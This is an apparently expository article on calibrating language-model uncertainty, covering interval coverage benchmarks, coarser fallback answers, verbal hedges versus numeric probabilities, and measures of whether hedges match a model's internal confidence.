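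They present the tunnel as an assumption, however, and a more ordinary explanation fits the coverage figures equally well. A model may have learned what a typical range looks like and write one of about that width whether the prompt specifies 90% or 99%. Repeating the question would help to separate the two explanations. The ranges should shift up and down between replies if the tunnel hypothesis is right, but stay in place if the model is copying a typical width around a fixed best guess, in which case combining them would not help.

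### Newer models and harder questions

The models that Epstein and colleagues tested on FermiEval were small even then, and they are now old. QuantSightBench is better evidence about large models. Qin and Andriushchenko used news articles to collect 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as how large the silver supply deficit would be in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the training data of all eleven models ended. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% range.

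None of them reached 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%. Coverage was worst for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

Hobor and colleagues found much lower coverage on 400 questions of a different kind, which asked for figures such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the answers from raw survey data so that the models could not recall a published number.

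| Test | Questions | Confidence requested | Ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FermiEval | 500 orders of magnitude | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 400 population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and its settings |
| QuantSightBench | 1,000 forecasts | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1%, depending on the model |

Claude Opus 4.5 took part in both of the 2026 studies. Its 95% ranges contained the true value for 43% of the population statistics. In the forecasting study, when it had background information but no search tool, its 90% ranges contained the true value for between 65% and 73% of the questions. Differences in the questions and in the wording of the prompts may each explain some of this gap. In their sample prompt, Hobor and colleagues request a "95% confidence interval", which to a statistician can mean the margin of error of a survey.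 For a survey of 500 people, that is at most about four percentage points either way. If a model gave a plausible margin of error, its range would be far narrower than one that reflected its own uncertainty about the figure.

The studies' results also differ on whether longer reasoning helps. In QuantSightBench, more reasoning raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but had no effect on GPT-5.1's. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit for coverage or accuracy. They found that larger models had better coverage than smaller ones from the same company (43% for Opus 4.5 against 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5).

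In QuantSightBench, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, so the leading models of late 2026 may come closer to 90% coverage. All eleven models also tended to give wider ranges, relative to the true value, on questions where their estimates were further off, so the width of a range gave some indication of which answers to distrust. Naming a confidence level in the prompt helped too. Without one, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and its log interval score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. A person who wants a usable range should therefore ask for one at a stated confidence level.

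Coverage and the interval score sometimes rank models differently. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better log interval score, because it placed its ranges closer to the truth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were often wide and in the wrong place, and they missed about a third of the answers, so the model was not simply too cautious or too confident.

### Answers without numbers

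Many answers aren't numerical ranges but can still be wide or narrow. "In 1857" allows one year, while "in the 19th century" allows a hundred. "London" allows fewer places than "England". The wider answer in each pair is less likely to be wrong, just as a range of 0 to 100 weeks is less likely to be wrong than 10 to 16.

Measuring the width of such answers takes some ingenuity. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, count how many things a description fits. Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. They turn the counts into a score between 0 and 1:

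information = 1 − log(number of people the description fits) / log(number of people)

"Born in London" scores 0.39, "born in England" scores 0.28, and "is a person" scores 0 because it fits everyone. A writer who is unsure of the city can therefore name the country and keep about 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim would lose all of it.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) why listeners learn something from how precise a speaker's answer is. His maxim of quantity tells speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires, and no more. His maxim of quality tells them not to say things for which they lack evidence. In one of his examples, a man planning a holiday in France wants to visit a friend and asks where the friend lives. The reply is "somewhere in the South of France", which is too vague for planning a visit, so he concludes that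 the speaker doesn't know which town.

If a speaker answers without naming the town, the listener infers that the speaker doesn't know it, assuming that a cooperative person would have named it if they could. A coarse answer therefore implies that the speaker knows nothing more precise. If the speaker does know the town, the answer is true but still leaves the listener with a false belief, so needless vagueness is misleading as well as unhelpful.

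Listeners sometimes prefer a narrower estimate even when it misses the true number. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to choose between estimates. One question was about the number of countries in the United Nations, then 159. Most people chose "140 to 150" over "50 to 300", although only the second contains the true number. Yaniv and Foster explained such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. People forgave a miss if it was small relative to the width of the estimate, but they also marked an estimate down for being wide.

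The interval score would also rank the narrow estimate higher, as those people did, if the estimates were 90% ranges. "140 to 150" has a width of 10 and misses by 9, so it scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, compared with 250 for "50 to 300" (lower is better). At 99% the order reverses, because the penalty for the miss rises to 1,800. Whether the narrow estimate is better therefore depends on how much certainty the speaker claimed for it.

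In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster reported that when people gave ranges they were 95% sure of, the ranges missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. They suggested that people were following the habits of conversation, giving narrower, more informative ranges because an honest 95% range is often too wide to be useful to a listener. Pressure to be informative can therefore produce overconfidence, and penalizing errors can have the opposite effect by making answers vague.

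### Teaching a model to back off

Several methods let a model replace a detail it can't support with a coarser claim that it can. The simplest is to ask the model several times and keep what the answers share. If it gives various dates for Albert Einstein's birth that all fall in 1879, it can answer "1879". In 2024 Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed DRAG, a method of this kind that combines several sampled answers into the most specific one consistent with them. They also built a set of questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. If the question is who wrote *The Golden Gate*, "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist" all count as correct.

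Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to do this in a single reply. They asked each model when and where well-known people were born and died, repeating each question 20 times. They then trained the model to give the most detailed answer that at least 16 of the 20 replies supported. If the replies had nothing in common at any level of detail, they trained the model to say "I don't know". The target answer depended on what the model said consistently, whether or not it was true.

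They scored dates by how far an answer narrows a 1,000-year period towards a single day. A correct full date earns 1, a correct year 0.54, a correct decade 0.36 and a correct century 0.18. Declining earns 0, and a wrong answer at any level of detail earns −1. If a model is certain of the year and has probability *p* of getting the full date right, the expected score for giving the full date is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. This is higher than the 0.54 for giving just the year only when *p* is above 0.77.

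Accuracy alone would have rewarded making every answer vague here, just as coverage does. Ellinger and Groh tried cutting every date to the same level of precision, chosen afterwards to get the best score. Cutting every date to the century raised the accuracy of the smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, from 14% to 87%, but the model averaged only 0.03 points per question. Cutting every date to the year gave Qwen3.5-9B 84% accuracy and 0.29 points. After training, Qwen3.5-9B was less accurate, at 70%, but scored 0.38 points because it kept the full date where its replies agreed.

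The three smaller models all beat the uniform cut in this way, on places as well as dates, though the margin for LFM's dates was negligible. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, did not, scoring 0.16 points on dates after training compared with 0.30 when every date was cut to the year. On new types of question, training also led it to replace many honest refusals with wrong answers. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the fixed rule of 16 out of 20 may have made it answer too readily.

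On three further sets of questions, all four trained models were more likely to make an answer coarser when the original model's confidence had been low. A model that had merely learned to be vague would show no such difference. The size of the effect varied greatly. The odds of a coarser answer were eleven times higher at low confidence than at high confidence for Qwen on one set, but only 1.3 times higher for LFM on another.

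A scoring rule can easily favour empty answers. Ellinger and Groh also ranked pairs of answers by a rule that puts any correct answer above a refusal and any refusal above a wrong answer, and considers detail only when both answers are correct. Generic answers such as "an author" are always correct, so under this rule they won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained.

### Backing off in longer answers

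A biography contains dozens of claims, some much more likely to be true than others. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures were almost two decades older. Goren and colleagues note that Bard's sentence would have been true without the words "very first".

Goren and colleagues' method splits a draft into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. The program keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, and the model then assembles the results into a new text. Goren and colleagues compared this with deleting the doubtful claims, across the whole range of thresholds and on five models. For the same amount of information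 kept, using vaguer versions reduced the average share of false claims by about 21% in biographies and 13% in answers on other subjects. The method requires several extra rounds of text generation, which take about as long as giving the model more time to reason.

The gain was smaller where the drafts were already good. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4, 92.3% of which were supported by the evidence. For each claim, a program could keep the original, replace it with one coarser version or leave it out. They counted a coarse claim as worth 0.6 of a detailed one.

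| Treatment of the draft | Claims with support, out of those kept | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.3% | 100% |
| Keep or discard the whole answer | 98.3% | 63% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 92% |
| Back off, thresholds fixed in advance | 99.3% | 86% |
| Back off, thresholds tuned on other answers | 98.7% | 94% |

Rejecting whole answers is clearly wasteful, but deleting single claims works almost as well as making them coarser. The published totals imply that the tuned method made only about 260 claims (2%) coarser and deleted about 620. With the fixed thresholds, the program made about 2,100 claims coarser, most of them unnecessarily, to gain less than one percentage point of support.

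Conformal prediction can also set an answer's level of detail. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto used it in 2024 to decide how many doubtful claims to drop from an answer so that what remained would be correct with a chosen probability. Dropping claims doesn't help when an answer makes only one, so Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make the claim less specific. They ask a model the same question 100 times and group the replies that mean the same thing. Starting with the most common answer, they add the most similar ones to form increasingly large sets, and have a second model describe each set in words. They then use questions with known answers to find how large the sets must be to reach the desired accuracy.

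"I don't know" corresponds to the set of all possible answers, just as "it varies" corresponds to the widest possible range. Between the extremes, accuracy rises as answers become less specific. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered "Kiev", which was wrong. A larger set of possible answers gave "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which was also wrong. The largest gave "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which was right. Giving less specific answers in this way made the small model Llama 3 8B more accurate than the much larger GPT-4o on a hard set of factual questions, even though it hadn't learned any new facts. Comparing the accuracy of two models therefore means little unless they answer at the same level of detail.

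### The narrowest answer the speaker can support

A coarse answer is honest if it is as precise as the question requires or as precise as the speaker can support. Someone who asks which century a bridge dates from needs only "the 19th". If she asks when it opened, the same reply is honest only if the speaker can't narrow it further; otherwise it is evasive.

As with "it varies", an experimenter can ask an assistant repeatedly for the year to check whether it withheld information. If the replies are scattered over the 1850s, for example, it could at least have named the decade.

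The result depends on how much support the experimenter requires. An assistant might be 50% sure of 1857, 80% sure of the 1850s and 99% sure of the century, so each of these is the narrowest answer that meets some required level of confidence. The assistant can avoid choosing between them by giving two at once, as in "the 1850s, and my best guess is 1857". A local historian could then start with the records for 1857 and move on to the rest of the 1850s if necessary.

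The narrowest answer may also be a short list. Jiang and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that names New York, Los Angeles and Chicago when asked for the largest city in the United States. To cover the first two, the method produces "a coastal city". That is true, but it also includes Miami, Seattle and dozens of other cities the model never named. "New York or Los Angeles" is equally safe and far narrower. Ellinger and Groh's scoring has no way to grade alternatives, so it cannot give credit for such an answer. Training a model on that score would not encourage it to give one, even when it had narrowed the answer to exactly two names.

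## Stating confidence in words or in numbers

Suppose an assistant tells the homeowner that her kitchen "will probably be finished by week 16". She might take this as a 60% chance or a 90% chance, and the difference could affect whether she invites guests for week 17. "About 80%" would be harder to misread, but it can look like the result of a calculation that nobody made. Intelligence agencies argued about whether to use words or numbers long before language models existed.

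### What hedges mean to people

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the wording, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

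Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table that tied five phrases to odds. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. An earlier version had eleven phrases, but Kent decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions.

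He used "possible", without a modifier, for events that were neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds the analyst could not estimate. He objected to "serious possibility" because it implies odds without specifying them. In his view, writers use such phrases when an estimate is difficult, because they sound definite but leave nobody responsible for them. He made the same complaint about "it appears", since the reader can't tell to whom it appears so.

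Kent also noticed that combining hedges makes the writer's confidence unclear. If "we believe" means 75% and "likely" means 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. But the writer almost always still means 75% and has added "we believe" out of modesty. When an assistant writes "I think it's probably 1857", the reader likewise has to guess whether "I think" lowers the confidence.

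A survey published beside Kent's essay shows which words cause the trouble. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts what percentage they attached to each of 41 expressions, and put some of the same questions to 63 policy officers. These are some of the analysts' answers:

| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
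| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

"Likely" and "probably" did well, but the analysts used these words in their work, and the general public reads them more loosely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues reported from a survey in 24 countries that lay readers took the panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended.

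People who rate the hedges of language models disagree too. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. They kept only the ratings within one standard deviation of careful raters' average for that level of confidence, which left about a quarter. Some of the rest came from inattentive raters, but Tao and colleagues accept that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". Terranova and colleagues asked for a range instead of a single figure. English speakers' ranges were 23 points wide on average, and some people's ranges for the same sentence did not overlap.

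Misreadings of this kind can have serious consequences. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes one from before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The officer who drafted the report thought readers would take that as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

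### What rounding to words costs

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, a few words could not distinguish as many probabilities as numbers can. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss of precision with 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal categories, replaced each forecast with its category's midpoint, and calculated how much the Brier score worsened.

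With two categories, roughly what "we believe" and "we doubt" provide, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%. Three categories correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the official vocabulary of US intelligence. The table gives the average worsening, with the median in brackets. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
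|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 40% (10%) |
| Three | 12% (7%) | 6% (4%) | 236% (55%) |
| Two | 31% (22%) | 15% (10%) | 562% (142%) |

Rounding hurts the best forecasters so much because their expected Brier penalty, *p*(1 − *p*), is small, and rounding a belief *p* to *c* adds (*c* − *p*)² to it. Someone who is rightly 60% sure has an expected penalty of 0.24, and rounding to 75% adds only 0.0225, or 9%. For someone who is rightly 99% sure, the same rounding adds 0.0576 to an expected penalty of 0.0099, making it nearly seven times as large. An assistant that answers most questions correctly is like the second forecaster, so expressing its confidence in crude words increases its penalty by a larger proportion as it improves.

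The choice of categories also matters. The official vocabulary has seven unevenly spaced categories, with narrow ones at the extremes, such as "almost certain" for 95% to 99%. Rounding forecasts to these categories worsened the average score by only 0.7% for all forecasters and 6% for superforecasters. A small vocabulary can therefore preserve nearly all of a forecaster's information if it distinguishes "very likely" from "almost certain" and readers know the definitions.

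This calculation understates what is lost by using words. The researchers did the rounding themselves, in effect assuming that a reader would interpret each word as the exact midpoint of its category. Kent's colleagues, whose interpretations of one phrase ranged from 20% to 80%, would have lost far more.

The extra digits in the forecasts carried information, even among untrained volunteers, though for that group seven categories captured almost all of it. This is evidence against the view of many analysts that vagueness is more honest. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction.

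In one exception, the median score for all forecasters improved by 0.5% when the researchers rounded the most extreme forecasts to seven equal categories, because many people had been too sure of themselves. An assistant that says "99%" too readily might benefit from rounding too, but correcting its numbers against past results would fix the overconfidence without discarding the sound forecasts.

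### Stated numbers and token probabilities

In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They measured how often the model got each type of problem right, then trained it to give that figure after its answer, either as a percentage or as a word such as "medium". The trained model remained moderately well calibrated on types of problem that were not in its training data.

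The following year, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that preference-tuned models could often state well-calibrated confidence without special training. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for a probability along with each answer. The stated numbers were usually better calibrated than the probabilities with which the models generated their answers, often with about half the calibration error.

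Terranova and colleagues found the opposite order in 2026. They tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. The best-calibrated signal was the probability a model gave its answer letter, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges, which they converted to numbers using human ratings, and last the numbers the models stated.

The type of question probably explains part of this reversal, because token probabilities in a free answer also reflect the choice of wording. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options, the average token probability had a calibration error of 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for hedges. Their models were also much smaller than GPT-4, and bigger models tended to be better calibrated by every method.

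The models sometimes stated less than 25% confidence in their choice among four options, which is incoherent because the most likely of four options always has at least a 25% chance. They also favoured multiples of five. This is not a fault in itself, since about three quarters of the forecasts in Friedman and colleagues' data were also multiples of five, and rounding a calibrated 73% to 75% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

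Asking a model to hedge can also make its token probabilities less well calibrated. The calibration error of the answer letter's probability was 0.11 when the model simply answered, but 0.28 when it had to phrase the answer with a suitable hedge. Experimenters comparing a model's words with its token probabilities therefore have to decide whether to take those probabilities from the plain answer or the hedged one.

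### Hedges against numbers

Comparing hedges with numbers requires converting the hedges to numbers first, so Tao and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the average human rating of a hedged sentence. They then asked ten models the short factual questions in SimpleQA in several ways. In one version the model just answered, in another it was told to hedge when unsure, and in a third it had to state its confidence as a number.

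When the models were given no instruction about confidence, their hedges did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. For six of the ten models, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.51, which is about chance. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised the AUROC for every model, though sometimes only slightly. The table compares these prompted hedges with numerical confidence for four of the models.

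| Model | Calibration error, hedges | Calibration error, numbers | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Hedges had lower calibration error than numbers for seven of the ten models. Numbers discriminated better for five models and hedges for four, and they tied for one.

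Claude Sonnet 4's confidence numbers were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its hedges separated them well. GPT-5's numbers, in contrast, carried information about which answers were right that its hedges did not. Someone who tested only the less informative form would have concluded that the model could not tell when it was likely to be wrong. Developers therefore need to test each model in both forms, and to repeat the test for new models, since these models are all more than a year old.

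However, the scores for hedges depend on the translation. The small model stands in for an average reader, and most ratings that disagreed with the average were removed. Real readers would differ more, so a hedge that is calibrated for the average reader could still mislead many individuals. The AUROC figures also count a refusal as an answer with zero confidence, so a model earned credit both for its choice of hedges and for declining questions it would have got wrong.

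### Does a model use a hedge consistently?

A model could use hedges differently from people and still be understood, as long as it used them consistently. If "perhaps" always went with 90% internal confidence, users could learn what it meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models match each hedge to a consistent level of internal confidence.

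They ran 13 models on 11 sets of questions and instructed them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They estimated the model's internal confidence in each sentence by repeated sampling. For each model and set of questions, they averaged that confidence over all the sentences containing "I think" and took the result as the phrase's meaning. They did the same for every hedge the model used at least ten times, and for sentences without a hedge.

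They then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. The second and third columns below show how far off the predictions were, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. The last column shows how much the hedges differed from one another, measured as the standard deviation of their average confidences divided by the mean.

| Model | Error on the same set of questions | Error on a different set | Spread between hedges |
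|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A dictionary that translates GPT-5's hedges into percentages, compiled from its answers to one set of questions, would be off by an average of 26 percentage points when applied to another set. For most models, the confidence behind a given hedge was higher on sets they answered more accurately. "I think" may go with 90% confidence on an easy quiz and 60% on a hard one, so the user would need to know how hard the quiz was to interpret it.

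Gemini 3.1 Pro looks the most consistent, but its hedges hardly differed in confidence. If they averaged 80% confidence, a spread of 0.08 would mean a standard deviation of only about 6 points. If all of a model's sentences had the same confidence, there would be no prediction error, but its hedges would be as uninformative as "60% sure" on every answer.

The models scored better on ranking, but much of that score came from the contrast between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. Most models kept their hedges in a similar order of confidence from one set of questions to the next, with rank correlations of about 0.7 or more, where 1 means an identical order. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user of these models can learn something from the presence of a hedge,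 but much less from whether it is "probably" or "possibly".

Within each family, larger models were generally more stable but no better at separating their hedges. A prompt that told models they had good access to their own uncertainty reduced this separation. With that prompt, the spread between Llama 3.1 8B's hedges fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

### Hedges in other languages

Unlike a number, a hedge may mean different things to speakers of different languages. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers of seven languages rate sentences that a language model had written at four levels of certainty. Japanese speakers gave the most certain sentences lower probabilities than speakers of the other languages did, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain sentences higher ones. The average range was 34% to 60% in Japanese and 47% to 69% in Italian.

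Each language had at most ten raters and only 80 sentences. The sentences were not word-for-word translations, so part of the difference may come from the sentences themselves. Even so, a developer can't calibrate an assistant's hedges in English, translate them and assume they are still calibrated.

Stating confidence as a number solves the problem of how readers interpret it, but the model's own calibration also varies by language. Averaged over the ways of measuring confidence, calibration was better in English than in any other language tested, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. The models were also less accurate in other languages, but calibration still differed by language after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

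### Turning a known probability into words

In these experiments, a bad hedge might come from poor self-knowledge or poor choice of words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, isolated the choice of words by giving models the probabilities. They asked nine models to describe simulated forecasts of events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. Each forecast was a list of 100 estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, of one probability.

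The model had to pick one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". Two forecasts can give the same likelihood with different certainty. We can be very sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a new restaurant's 50% chance of surviving its first year might be a guess that could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

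The score ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with a deduction for phrases the model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same forecast. On average, its choices were within 8 percentage points of the meanings experts assign to the phrases. Qwen3-32B was next with 0.78, and most smaller models did much worse.

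GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on the certainty of the forecast, and no model scored above 0.40. The models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" no matter how tightly the estimates clustered. Giving them the summary figures instead of the raw list did not help, so arithmetic was not the problem.

The test may explain part of this failure. Based on the published settings, the standard deviation was about 7 percentage points for even the least certain forecasts, and under 2 for the most certain. A sensible person might call all of them fairly certain, and would then lose marks for never saying "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same answers against the variance of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

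GPT-5.4 could therefore put "85%" into suitable words when given the number. If a capable model hedges badly about its own answers, a lack of vocabulary is probably not the reason.

### What readers do with each form

Small differences in wording can change how people use an answer. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. This does not prove that the two phrases differ, but it fits Kent's complaint about "it appears", since "it's not clear" could mean that nobody knows rather than that the speaker is unsure.

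Without such signals, people tend to trust models too much. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

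The largest of these experiments found much weaker effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. Below the answer, some saw confidence given as "high" or "low", some saw it given as 85% or 30%, and others saw source icons, with or without a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". A control group saw only the answer.

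People who saw a high-confidence signal rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a low one rated it at 3.62. That is a tiny response to a large difference in stated confidence. If people had taken "30%" to mean that the answer was probably wrong, their ratings should have dropped below the middle of the scale. Percentages did not change ratings detectably more than words did. People trusted answers with a percentage least and those with a plain label most, but the gap was again small.

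The setting may have weakened the effects. Participants saw only one screenshot, so they had no chance to learn whether this chatbot's "30%" was worth heeding. They also had nothing to decide, whereas Kim's participants had to commit to an answer. The experiment shows that a label on a single answer does little by itself, but it didn't test how people would respond after a month of seeing reliable labels.

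Interviews suggest another reason, which is that a percentage is precise only if the reader knows what it measures. Warren and colleagues asked eight users what a chatbot's confidence meant to them. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Most preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, yet several switched between meanings during the conversation.

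After rating the answers, the 5,151 participants learned whether the chatbot had been right. Their trust fell sharply if it had been wrong, and fell most when it had been confident. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots might therefore do well to err on the side of low confidence. This is a poor rule for honesty, because a chatbot that understated its confidence on every answer would avoid blame for its errors without helping users tell which answers to rely on.

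### Choosing between words and numbers

Numbers are clearly better than words for checking an assistant. Anyone with a record of its answers can calculate a calibration error, an AUROC or a Brier score from figures like "80%" without first deciding what the assistant meant. If it says "probably", a dispute about its calibration can always become a dispute about what the word means. A developer can also correct the numbers if they are too high.

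The worry about false precision is mostly about unnecessary digits. An assistant that can't tell 70% from 73% can say "about 70%". Rounding to the nearest ten adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, although the assistant should use finer steps near certainty, because 99% and 90% call for different precautions. A more serious problem is a number that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, like Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence on SimpleQA. Such a number misleads more than a vague word would, because it looks like a measurement. A developer should check for this problem before showing a model's numbers to users.

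Verbal hedges fit into ordinary sentences, so an assistant can attach a different one to each claim in a paragraph, where a percentage after every clause would be tiresome. They can also show whose doubt it is and where it comes from, as "I don't remember the exact year" does. For some models, they have been more informative than numbers. Their main weakness is that the writer and the reader may define them differently.

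Using words and numbers together removes much of that weakness. In Budescu and colleagues' survey, printing the numerical range beside the climate panel's terms brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning. Friedman and colleagues also recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions instead of replacing them. The homeowner's assistant could write, "It will probably be finished by week 16 (about an 80% chance), and the main risk is late cabinets." She can use the number to judge how much to rely on the date, and the words to understand what the number refers to and what to watch.

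In a long answer, the assistant could give numbers for the claims that matter most to the user's decision and use a few hedges with fixed meanings for the rest. The rounding results suggest that about seven hedges would be enough, if some are reserved for near certainty. The developer would have to publish the definitions and test the model against them, since the models Liu and Cohan studied did not use hedges with consistent meanings unprompted.

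## Whether a hedge matches the model's own confidence

A developer who publishes that "probably" means 75% still has to check whether the assistant says "probably" when it is about 75% confident. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed a score for how well an answer's hedging matches the model's confidence. Unlike calibration, the score applies to a single answer and can be computed without knowing whether that answer is right.

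### The faithfulness score

The method splits a reply into its claims and takes two measurements of each claim *A*, both between 0 and 1.

Decisiveness, dec(*A*), is the probability a reader would give to the claim being true, judging only by the reply. Another language model, Gemini Ultra, estimated this probability. Its estimates for hedges such as "highly likely" generally agreed with a survey of how people read those phrases.

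Confidence, conf(*A*), is the model's internal confidence, measured here as the share of 20 new replies that do not contradict the claim. The score is then

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |dec(*A*) − conf(*A*)|

In one of the paper's examples, a model answers a question about Barack Obama. It says without hedging that he is an American politician, then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Suppose a reader takes the first claim as certain and gives the second a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also that none of the 20 new replies contradicts the first claim and one contradicts the second.

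| Claim | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is an American politician | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| He was born in 1961 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.45)/2, or about 0.78. Without "I think" and "I'm not sure", the reply would score about 0.98, because the model rarely gives another year. If ten of the 20 replies had named another year, the hedged version would score 1 and the unhedged version 0.75.

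The claim that Obama is a politician halves the penalty in this example, so a model could raise its score by adding facts that nobody doubts. The 2024 experiments avoided this by using questions whose answers contain one claim. Twenty replies also give only a rough measure of confidence. If a model would name 1961 half the time, its measured confidence is typically about 0.11 above or below 0.5, so a small gap on one answer may be due to chance.

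### From one answer to a whole model

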